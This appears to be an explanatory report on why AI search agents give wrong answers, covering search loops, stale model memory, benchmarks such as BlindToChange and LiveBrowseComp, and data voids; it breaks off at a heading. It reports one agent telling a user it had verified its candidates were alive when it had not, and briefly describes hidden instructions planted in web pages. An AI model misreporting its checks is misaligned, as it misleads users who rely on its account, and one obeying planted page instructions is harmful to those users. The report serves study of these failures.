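# How long-tail, outdated and misleading web pages cause errors in AI search agents

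## How search agents work and three ways web evidence goes wrong

A search agent is a language model that issues web queries, reads the results and writes an answer, often over several rounds. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all work this way when they look something up for a user. The model writes a query as text, the software around it passes the query to a search engine, and the results come back as text for the model to read. What the agent finds therefore depends on the search engine's ranking, which it does not control, and on pages that anyone may have written. If those pages are few, old or false, the answer can be wrong even when the model has read them correctly.

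### One run, from question to answer

In an invented example, a user asks how much it costs to take a bicycle on the ferry from Port Ellery to the island of Saint Brannock this summer.

The model first decides whether to search. OpenAI and Google both say in their developer documentation that it bases this choice on the content of the prompt. According to Anthropic's equivalent page, *Web search tool*, Claude searches for news, current prices and facts about people, organisations or products that may have changed, but answers without searching on established facts, mathematics or coding concepts. A ferry fare is a price, so a question about one should lead to a search. Developers can make a search more or less likely through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

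The agent then writes a search query, which is rarely the user's sentence as typed. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined chat logs donated by users of four chatbots. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the chatbots' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The ferry question might become "saint brannock ferry bicycle fare 2026". Including the year may lead the engine to favour pages that print it, and leaving out the island's name will bring up some other ferry. Some agents send several queries in parallel, others one after another. Microsoft also offers a simpler mode, without reasoning, that forwards the user's own words to the search tool and bases the answer on the top-ranked sources.

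The search engine returns a ranked list. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines each result as a URL, a title, a snippet (the short summary under the title) and, when available, the extracted text of the page. Anthropic's tool adds the date the site was last updated. That date may not reflect the age of a fare, because an operator may redesign its pages in May and leave a three-year-old fare table unchanged. Amani and colleagues found that the average number of results per query ranged from about 5 on DeepSeek to about 14 on ChatGPT, so an agent would usually not see a good page ranked twentieth.

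The agent picks pages from this list to read in full, often judging only by their titles and snippets. In OpenAI's tool, opening a page is a separate action, and another action finds a term within a long page. The agent cannot open every page because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Newer versions of Anthropic's tool have Claude write and run code that discards irrelevant results before they fill that window. The agent may also read a stored copy of a page instead of the live one. OpenAI lets developers turn off live access, which limits the tool to cached or indexed pages.

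Then the loop starts again. *Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on training retrievers for such agents, describes a cycle in which the model reasons about what is still missing, writes a query, adds the returned passages to its input, and repeats until it judges the information sufficient. According to Anthropic, this usually takes one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for some comparisons. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that each new query depends on what the agent has already read. If the first ferry page names an operator that gave up the route two years ago, the second query will probably contain that operator's name, and the agent will read more about the wrong company.

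Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. Google's tool links each citation to an exact span of the answer. OpenAI keeps a separate list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations, so a page can influence an answer without being cited. Readers can use a citation to find the page behind a sentence, but that page may be wrong.

### Model memory and retrieval

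A language model can answer many questions from memory, without searching the web. Model memory is what it can state using only its weights, the numbers set during training. Research papers usually call this "parametric" or "intrinsic" knowledge. It ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing.

In practice, a model's knowledge cutoff is imprecise. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model, a training data cutoff, when the data end, and a reliable knowledge cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these are July 2025 and February 2025. For the newer Haiku 5.5, both are in June 2026, according to *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of how recent models' financial knowledge is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a developer's stated date may cover only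 the main body of training text, and that user preference data, which developers collect later, can add small amounts of newer information. Models also don't learn everything before the cutoff equally well, because a recent change competes with years of older text about the same subject. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, gives this as one reason models may still describe the old administrative map.

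Researchers isolate a model's memory by removing all search tools and asking the same question again, a method called closed-book answering. If the model answers correctly without search but incorrectly with it, the web evidence caused the error.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. In its usual form a program does this once per question, over a collection that the developer has chosen. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, draw the practical consequence. The developer of a RAG system can inspect the collection and repair it in advance, whereas the developer of a search agent depends on an open web that keeps changing and on somebody else's ranking. Luo and colleagues compare the designs along these lines:

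| Design | Where the text comes from | Who writes the query | Searches per question | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | A curated or private collection | The user | One | Short answer |
| Agentic search | The open web, through a search service | The agent | Several | Short answer with citations |
| Deep research | The open web, forums, PDFs, private files | A planner and its sub-agents | Tens to hundreds | Long report with citations |

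Ranking often takes two stages. A fast first pass picks perhaps a hundred candidates out of millions of documents by comparing words or numerical summaries of meaning. A reranker then scores each candidate against the query more carefully, and only the top few reach the model. Some ranking formulas also include a recency prior, a term that raises the score of newer documents.

### Long-tail, obsolete and misleading pages

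The ferry can illustrate all three ways in which web evidence fails an agent.

A long-tail question is about something that few pages cover and few people ask about. If Saint Brannock has sixty residents, the only source for a bicycle fare may be a PDF on the parish council's site. The agent may never find it, or may find it and have nothing to check it against. The extreme case is a data void, a search term for which little or no reliable content exists.

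An obsolete page was correct when its author wrote it but no longer is. Suppose the ferry company published a fare table in 2023, raised its prices this spring and left the old table online. The company hasn't deceived anyone, and nothing on the page looks wrong, so the agent can discover the error only by checking when the fares applied.

A misleading page leads a reader to a false answer because it is deliberately false, contains a mistake or answers a slightly different question. A ticket reseller may make up a low fare to attract clicks, or a travel blogger may mistype the real one. The hardest pages to spot are accurate but give the fare for a motorcycle, or for the boat from another port. Pages can mislead without an attacker being involved. Dong and colleagues list deliberate manipulation of search rankings, but also content farms (sites that mass-produce thin articles, usually to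 earn advertising money) and inaccuracies in otherwise reputable sources such as Wikipedia.

These conditions do more harm when they occur together. The only page about an obscure route may be the 2023 fare table, which is clearly relevant and comes from the operator itself. On a busier route, the agent would at least find a newer page that contradicts it. A false page also goes uncontradicted when nobody else has written about its subject. On popular subjects, obsolete pages can outnumber the correct one, as when dozens of travel sites copied the fare of a famous ferry before it changed. An old page can also look current, for instance when a site automatically prints "updated 2026" above a table that no one has touched.

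### Invented content and hidden instructions

Two other problems resemble these but need different remedies. One is invented content, which most papers call hallucination. The model states a fare that it found nowhere or cites a page that does not exist, and a reader can catch this by opening the citation. When the web evidence is at fault, the cited page exists and contains the claim, so checking the answer against its source will not reveal the error. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tests agents on document collections, therefore counts wrong documents and misread pages separately from hallucination.

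Hidden instructions, or indirect prompt injection, are commands placed in a page for the model to follow. For example, a page might contain an order to recommend a certain ferry company, written in white letters on a white background. A misleading page, such as one with a false fare table, may contain no commands for a filter to detect, but the model may still treat its content as true. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent may reject an instruction and still use fabricated evidence in its answer.

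### The chain of steps

To get the right answer from the web, an agent has to search, use the right query, retrieve a good page, prefer that page to the others it finds, and apply it correctly to the question. The ferry run can fail at any of these steps. The agent may quote a fare from memory, search for the wrong ferry, miss the parish council's PDF, or trust the reseller over the operator. It may also open the right table but read off only the passenger fare and leave out the bicycle.

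Researchers divide this chain at different points. Luo and colleagues separate what an agent fetches from what it accepts as true. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), on a more structured search method for agents, distinguishes three failures. In a retrieval failure, no page with the needed evidence appears in the results. In a selection failure, such a page appears but the agent never opens it. In a synthesis failure, the agent reads the page but still answers wrongly. In one selection failure from that paper, the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque, and three of the four pages with the evidence were in the results. The agent twice opened sections of a list of the largest mosques instead, and answered "Faisal Mosque". *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes only a retrieval gap, where the agent never reached the evidence, and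 a utilization gap, where it found the evidence but still answered wrongly. Better queries or ranking can close a retrieval gap, while a utilization gap calls for better reading and reasoning.

A failed step is seldom visible from outside the agent. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that search agents rarely crash, and that one early mistake instead carries through the later reasoning to a final answer that still reads fluently.

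Even quite reliable steps make a rather unreliable chain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time and that the steps are independent of one another. The chance that all five succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or about 77%. Nearly one run in four breaks somewhere, though no single step fails more than one time in twenty. To bring the whole chain back up to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

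Real steps are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. A later round of searching can repair an earlier failure, and a model that never searches may remember the right fare. Failures also cluster. In the search logs behind *QREF* (2026), a method for improving agents' queries, vague and near-duplicate queries tended to occur together. If each step still succeeds 95% of the time overall, the share of runs with no failures can be anywhere from 75%, if no two failures occur in the same run, to 95%, if every step fails in the same runs.

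Clustering therefore raises the average success rate, but that average can hide very poor results on some questions. Suppose nine questions in ten are easy, with every step at 99%, and one in ten is hard, with every step at 59%. Each step still succeeds on 95% of all questions. If the steps are independent within each group, the agent completes the chain on about 86% of questions overall, up from 77%. But it succeeds on about 95% of the easy questions and only 7% of the hard ones. The question about the bicycle fare to Saint Brannock is one of the hard ones, because its only source is one old page.

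## When an agent trusts its memory instead of checking the web

An agent decides whether to search before it has read any pages, so it can rely only on the developer's instructions, the user's request and its own memory. If that memory is out of date, the agent may answer without searching because the matter seems settled, or it may search with queries based on the outdated fact. Suppose its memory includes an £8 fare for bicycles on the Saint Brannock ferry. It may quote that fare without searching, or it may find this summer's timetable but not check whether the ferry still takes bicycles.

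### Inconsistent decisions to search

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the president of Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine Wired asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it, according to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Wired also asked Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that reports of it came from misinformation. Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake (Marcus, *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*), so the news could already be found.

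Wired attributed the errors to the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the centre asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. One question asked on two dates is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that the cutoff is not the whole explanation.

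Searching costs money and slows the answer, so chatbot companies use automatic routing to predict which prompts need it, but they do not disclose how the routing works. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led the model to use less computation on it. Users cannot see these flags, and CJR therefore calls the failure a product defect, at least where a company advertises live search to keep answers current.

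### Requests that never mention the changed fact

Unlike the Maduro question, which named the event, many requests depend on a fact that the user never mentions. For example, in *BlindToChange*, a benchmark from October 2026, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search switched on, for a five-day Normandy itinerary. The model included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it was open. The museum is closed until October 2027. When they asked the same model whether the museum would be open, it found the closure and suggested alternatives.

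The benchmark turns this contrast into a measurement. It starts from an update u = (f_old, f_new), a fact before and after some event. K_old and K_new stand for what is known about the world before and after, and A(q; K) is the set of valid answers to a question q given K. It has to be a set because a request for recommendations has many good answers. A probe for the update is any question whose valid answers the update changes:

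Q(u) = {q : A(q; K_old) ≠ A(q; K_new)}.

A direct probe asks which of the two facts holds, for example, whether the museum is open. Every other question in Q(u) is an indirect probe. The Normandy itinerary question is one, because a plan that includes the museum was valid before the closure but no longer is.

The museum example is only an illustration. The benchmark covers two kinds of event, deaths of public figures and ends of terms of office. Each indirect probe asks for recommendations, and the person was an obvious choice until the event ruled them out. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct probe asks whether he is alive, and the indirect probe asks for veteran British computer scientists who have criticised early programming languages and could write a new foreword. Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on 28 March. The indirect probe about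 her asks for leaders of European capitals who could sign a pledge on the "15-minute city" on behalf of their cities.

An answer to an indirect probe is correct if it does not recommend the disqualified person. But an agent might leave Hoare out by luck, without learning of his death. Phukan and colleagues therefore ran each request three times with search off and kept it for a given model only if the model recommended the person all three times. Every model thus scores zero on its own set without search, so they could credit correct answers to searching. This is a reasonable inference, though a search could also bring up other names that push the person off the list. But most of the answers marked correct mentioned the person, usually with a note about the death or departure.

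The events are 2,078 deaths and 751 ended terms between February and June 2026, taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each event had five candidate requests, and the filter removed most of these requests. Of the 10,390 requests about deaths, it kept between 530 (for MiMo-V2.5-Pro) and 3,092 (for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each model then answered up to 200 requests of each kind, and another language model graded the answers. A human grader agreed with the grading model on at least 98.5% of the sampled answers.

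Eight models took the test in up to two set-ups, each at low and high reasoning effort. In the first, the model used its own provider's search tool, as ordinary users would. The second gave all models the same search tool and recorded every query. Its system prompt stated the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff, and told the model to search for anything that might have changed since. The results from this shared set-up, in per cent correct, were:

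| Model | Deaths, direct, high effort | Deaths, indirect, low effort | Deaths, indirect, high effort | Ended terms, indirect, low effort | Ended terms, indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0 | 26.5 | 60.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 35.5 | 94.5 | 83.5 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 31.0 | 77.5 | 48.5 | 86.0 |
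| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 87.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100.0 | no result | 78.0 | no result | 92.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100.0 | 66.5 | 86.5 | 92.5 | 93.5 |

The models could nearly always find a death when asked about it directly. At high effort, direct accuracy was at least 96.5% in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and set-up, and 86% in the other, MiMo-V2.5-Pro with its own search tool. With the providers' own tools, indirect accuracy on deaths was lower than direct accuracy by a median of 40.5 percentage points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For ended terms, the median gaps were 18.7 and 15.0 points.

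### What the agents searched for

The recorded queries show that, in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort in the shared set-up, at least 75% of failures on deaths came from runs in which the agent did not search or searched only for other things. One request was for veteran British artists known for iPad landscapes who could be commissioned for a new work. David Hockney had died on 11 June 2026, but Qwen3.7-Max recommended him after sending four queries about iPad art, one of which included his name.

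Agents checked more often whether someone still held an office. In a median of 50% of failures on ended terms, the agent ran no query directly about the change. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models treat changes of office as routine. This would also explain why the gap is smaller for offices.

Other failures happened even though the agent searched. The hot-rod engine builder Ed Iskenderian died on 4 February 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for his name with the words "alive 2025" and found reports of his 104th birthday. It ranked him first and told the user it had verified that its candidates were alive. In another run, GLM-5.1's search results included a Sports Illustrated obituary of the quarterback Craig Morton, but it still proposed him for a museum project. A better query would have helped in the first case but not in the second.

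Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest indirect score on deaths in the shared set-up, mainly because it often did not search. It skipped the search on 68% of these requests at low effort and 23% at high effort, while no other model did so on more than 8%. When it made at least two searches, it answered 79% correctly at low effort and 78% at high effort, close to the other models. GPT-5.4 skipped the search on 58.5% of a common set of death requests at low effort. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of its requests and became the most accurate model.

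Extra reasoning thus helped mostly by getting agents to search. Between low and high effort, failures on deaths in which the agent ran no relevant search fell by 28.9 points on average, while accuracy rose by 28.1 points. Kimi-K2.6 already searched for deaths at low effort, and its score did not improve with more effort.

These percentages don't measure how often agents err in everyday use, because the benchmark was filtered to include only requests that the model strongly associates with one person, and only people whose situation has changed. Most requests for recommendations would meet neither condition. The benchmark also covers only two types of event, both about well-known people, so it doesn't show how agents handle closed shops, changed prices or new regulations.

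### Knowing the date without using it

In the shared set-up, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's instructions included the current date, but it still added "2025" to its query about Iskenderian. The published failures include similar cases, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro adding "2024 OR 2025" to a search about a German state premier who left office in May 2026.

One possible reason is that a model can state the right year without taking it into account elsewhere. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured two versions of the current year in the same model. The first is the year that the model states when asked, averaged over ten prompts. The second follows from verb tense. If a text begins "In 1960 there", the next word should be "was", and if it begins "In 2050 there", it should be "will". The implied current year is the first year y for which

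p_y(past) < p_y(future),

where p_y(past) is the combined probability of "was" and "were" after that year, and p_y(future) that of "is", "are" and "will". In 13 models that had not yet received instruction training, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

The researchers then repeated both tests with the current year in the system prompt set to each year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by verb tense matched in only 1.7%. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the year in the prompt.

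Those two figures come from one small model, OLMo2-1B, which the researchers had trained to use a year given in the prompt. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, always stated the target year, but the 27B model's verb tense matched that year in 53.3% of cases, the highest share among the models they tested, and the 9B model's in 1.1%. Most of the target years were also decades away from the training data, while a deployed agent usually has to adjust by a year or two.

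The year implied by a model's verb tense and the year it states seem to form at different stages of training. Verb tense follows the large body of text from the first stage, while the stated year settles during later training on instructions and answers. Retraining on text with shifted years and directly editing the model's weights also failed to change both together. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test search queries, so the link to queries such as "alive 2025" is a conjecture.

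Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, found a similar split between agents' reasoning and their advice. In their test, a user books an appointment, returns to the conversation weeks after the appointment date and asks how to plan the evening. The agent can check a clock but has no record of whether the user went. In 346 answers, the agent had access to the new date and its reasoning was visible. The agent noted in its reasoning that the appointment had passed in 342 of these, but in 116 of those 342 it still told the user to prepare for it.

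In 123 matched cases, agents that had to look up the time treated a past appointment as upcoming 73 times. They never made this error when the prompt stated that the date had passed. The conversations were invented and in Chinese, and the agents did not search the web. But the results suggest that adding today's date to an agent's instructions may not be enough, because the agent still has to work out which remembered facts the date affects.

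### Searching to confirm a guess

Memory also affects what an agent does after it starts searching. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) asked whether agents discover answers on the web or mostly use it to confirm what they already suspect. They began with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that developers often use to show how well their agents search. Each question has a chain of obscure clues and one short answer.

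In a first test with all search tools removed, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, the highest score of the six models. The lowest was 20.4%. These figures count a question as solved if any of four attempts is right, so they are higher than the single-attempt success rate. Across BrowseComp and three other benchmarks, the average without search was 38.9%. Some of the success that developers credit to search was therefore possible without it.

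Next they used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, to trace where the key information in each of the agents' queries first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries drew on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a document it had retrieved. The share passed 60% in later rounds, when the agents had more documents to draw on.

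Agents also made little use of good evidence when they found it. Fan and colleagues counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The share of supporting documents used ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers call the whole pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence", meaning agents form a guess from memory and use retrieval mainly to confirm it.

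*SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific search tasks, describes the same habit. Human experts narrowed their searches with filters and explicit names, whereas agents often guessed the target and then searched to confirm or reject the guess. This can be efficient if the guess is good, but otherwise the agent may gather a lot of accurate material about the wrong thing. According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, the remaining problem for the strongest agents is noticing when a search that looks coherent has fixed on the wrong person, place or organisation.

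### Whether removing the evidence is a fair test

Fan and colleagues also removed every document that supported the correct answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. The agents' searches then found only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. The six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any search tools, so agents that could have guessed the answer did worse after a fruitless search than with no search. Kimi-K2.6 scored 2.3%, against 25.5% without tools, and MiniMax M2.5 lost 36.5 points and ended at 8.0%.

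The two conditions gave models different instructions, which complicates the researchers' conclusion that a fruitless search pulls agents away from correct answers they already had. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to their best answer and make an educated guess when uncertain. The default search prompt told them to collect evidence from credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. The marking scheme counts a missing answer as wrong, so an agent that searched, found nothing and said so would lose a point it could have won by guessing.

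The wording is probably not the only cause. The two Kimi models normally ran with a different search prompt, and both fell below 3%. Agents that reached the limit on steps or text also received a final request to give an answer. Still, the published scores do not separate wrong answers from refusals, and the difference matters to users. Someone who asks about the ferry fare is better served by an agent that says it found no current fare than by one that makes a lucky guess with no source.

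The test collection has no supporting pages but still contains many distracting ones. Agents seldom face this on the open web, although a data void can look similar, so the test shows how they behave in an extreme case.

*DeepStress* (2026) ran a harsher test, giving agents only documents that were wrong about the fact in question, and got a partly different result. The agents still correctly answered many questions from HotpotQA, an older question set, apparently from memory. So a model can sometimes keep a correct answer even when every page contradicts it. The agents depended much more on the documents for BrowseComp-Plus, which the paper assumes models cannot answer from memory. That assumption is hard to reconcile with closed-book scores of 20% to 44%, though allowing four attempts may explain part of the difference.

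A fairer version of the removal test would give agents the same instructions with and without search, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. Until someone runs it, the drop from 26.1% to 6.2% is good evidence that agents do not fall back on their guesses when a search fails, but weaker evidence that searching has misled them.

### Questions too recent and obscure to remember

Fan and colleagues built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, to measure how well agents search without help from memory. Each of its 335 human-written questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six regularly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The researchers left out prominent events because developers may add those to a model during later training.

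One question was built from an eight-minute film released in March 2026, and the answer is the film's title. One clue is that a production company shares its name with a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. Other clues concern a second company and the film's theme. Other people checked that each question had only one answer and that no older page could replace the recent evidence. They discarded a question if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes.

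Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but its table shows drops from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of about 29. The ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 scored lowest on BrowseComp but scored above five of the other six open models on the new questions.

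To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both sets to people who had not helped write them. Each person had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. These results are the best evidence that the agents scored lower on the new questions because memory no longer helped them.

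It is unclear how much of the drop memory explains. If it were the only cause, the models that could answer the most questions without search should have lost the most points. But MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp from memory and lost 32.4 points, while GLM-5.1 answered only 23.3% from memory and lost 34.1. Some of the drop could come from the search service, since all the agents used the same one and it may cover recent and obscure pages less well. Scores can also fall because agents lack the background knowledge that helps them choose good queries, and using that knowledge is part of searching well, even when an agent does not already know the answer.

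### Getting agents to check

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to verify everything its answer relies on. Phukan and colleagues expect this to help but did not test it. They also point out that it is difficult because some of the assumptions behind an answer are unstated, such as that a recommended speaker is alive. The agent must first list these assumptions and then check each one for every candidate. If a candidate fails, the agent has to check the replacement as well.

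An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that a general reminder would help. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models, all now old, would look something up again after time had passed in a conversation, and compared their choices with those of human annotators. Even with timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65%, where random guessing would score 50%. A sentence telling the models that the environment may change and to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3. Training on the human choices brought large gains, though the researchers tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

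Checking everything is also wasteful, since many questions do not need a search. *SAAS* (2026) presents a training method that penalises an agent for searching when it can already answer from memory or has enough evidence. The method tracks what the model can answer, because this changes during training. *KbSD* (2026) proposes training for four situations, defined by whether the model's memory is reliable and whether the retrieved pages are. The agent learns when to use its memory, when to use the pages, and when to refuse to answer.

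Such methods need a way to tell whether memory is reliable, which is hard when a fact has changed. A model can give the same answer every time and still be out of date, as with all the people in BlindToChange. Phukan and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent weigh both how likely a fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. For example, few people die in a given month, but an invitation to someone who has died is useless.

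Other researchers change the training so that the model's answers have to depend on search. *SearchArt* (2026) has a model try each training question several times without tools, and keeps the question for the next check only if every attempt fails. *Search-G1* (2026) runs closed-book and evidence-removal tests during training. It uses the results to learn how to detect, from the model's internal activity, whether the model needed to search and whether its answer depended on what it found. These signals then help set the reward. For evaluation, *SearchAtlas* (2026) includes a measure that flags answers based directly on remembered facts that the agent never checked.

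Even a careful agent can check only the assumptions it thinks of. In an example from Phukan and colleagues, an agent planning a safari might confirm that a reserve is open and recommend it, without learning that a drought has driven the animals away. If the model had learned of the drought during training, it could have worked out that sightings would be poor. The researchers therefore propose updating models' memory more often, which would also shorten the period over which agents must check for changes.

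Developers have replaced most of the leading models in both papers, and no preprint up to early December 2026 appears to report a rerun, so it is unclear whether newer models do better on these two benchmarks. The appointment test by Su and colleagues suggests that progress can be quick. DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that the appointment date had passed but still told the user to prepare in 58 of 87 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of 84.

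## Long-tail questions with few reliable pages

Searching does not guarantee a correct answer to an obscure question, as the LiveBrowseComp scores showed. Even if the agent finds the parish council's PDF, the agent's answer about the Saint Brannock bicycle fare will be only as reliable as that one document.

### Why scarcity is dangerous in itself

A small calculation shows what the missing pages would have contributed. Assume that one page in five gives the wrong fare, that all the wrong pages give the same wrong fare, and that their authors made the mistake independently. An agent that reads one page is then wrong 20% of the time. An agent that reads five pages and sides with the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are:

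10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6% of the time. Mistakes are also easier to notice. All five pages are wrong in only about one case in 3,000, so a wrong page nearly always has a correct one beside it. With a single page, there is no disagreement to notice. The benefit disappears if the pages are not independent, and five travel sites that copied the same old table are worth no more than one.

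A page's ranking also depends on its competition. A poor page usually ranks below better ones when a subject is widely covered, but it ranks first when no other page covers the subject.

People who search for themselves can often tell that the results are thin, because they see only three links, or an unfamiliar blog, a forum thread and a few off-topic results. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a written answer omits these signs. In their invented example, a parent asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The seller made up the name, so every page about it is the seller's own. The parent still receives a confident answer, with several citations that don't show that the agent found no other pages.

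### Data voids and their five types

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018. Golebiewski and boyd note in *Data Voids* (2018) that far more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", and that far more has been written about basketball. Their 2019 report lists five types of data void that manipulators can exploit (summarised in Nieman Lab, 2019).

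Breaking news creates a void when people search for a name or place before reporters have published anything reliable. After the shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before official information did. News reports eventually fill the void, but until then a ranking that favours new pages can help the false ones. Jessica Brandt describes a recent case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims.

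Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators invent and publish pages about before the public hears of them. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019) gives the example of "crisis actors", which members of conspiracy forums coined for survivors and parents after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. The phrase reached national news six years later.

Some people still search for outdated terms that most writers have abandoned, so these searchers depend on whoever still publishes on the subject.

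A concept is fragmented when different names for the same subject lead to different sets of pages. In 2018, for example, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate sets of results.

Problematic queries contain a loaded or false premise that reliable sources do not address in the query's own words. Searching for "Did the Holocaust happen?" returned deniers' pages when little good material answered the question in that form.

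An agent writes its own queries, so it can sometimes avoid a void by using a more common name for the subject, but it can also end up in one by repeating the user's unusual wording. The typology covers only opportunities for manipulation, and the Saint Brannock fare fits none of its five types. Nobody has tried to exploit that gap, but a typing error in the council's PDF would mislead the agent as much as deliberate manipulation would. If a gap can be exploited for money, as with a small brand that few sites mention, a scam shop may fill it.

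### How common data voids are

Google Search has used three warning banners for data voids, which warn of results that are of doubtful quality, match the query poorly or are changing quickly. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran the same 1.4 million queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. In each run, about 1% of the queries produced a banner, and at least 97.9% of these banners warned of poor matches.

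Quality warnings appeared on only 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. The researchers suspect that Google dropped the warning banner around August 2024, since many of the affected queries still led to unreliable sites. One such query was "vril lizards droning process", a reference to a conspiracy theory about parasitic lizards.

Google's warnings covered few of the low-quality voids. Robertson and colleagues trained a model to recognise such voids from the query and its results. It flagged 0.44% to 1.16% of results pages, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. A simpler test, based on the average quality rating of the listed sites, flagged 0.63% to 0.83% of pages.

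These shares do not describe ordinary search traffic, because the queries came from social media posts that urged people to search for something, and each query counted once, however many people typed it. Earlier research had shown that such posts can lead to low-quality results. The sample was also mostly English and covered only Google, so the researchers think voids may be more common elsewhere. For an ordinary long-tail question, the 1% with poor matches is probably the more relevant figure, because a parish council's site would not lower a results page's quality rating even if its fare table were wrong.

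A void can also appear and disappear while the search term stays the same. *How to detect information voids using longitudinal data* compares the supply of information over time, measured through news articles and social media posts, with demand for it, measured partly through Wikipedia. It distinguishes five states, from void to overabundance, and finds that voids are associated with less credible content and more misinformation. Its real-world case is COVID-19 vaccines, which received enormous coverage, so a void can form even on a widely covered subject when demand temporarily exceeds supply.

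### One false page in an empty space

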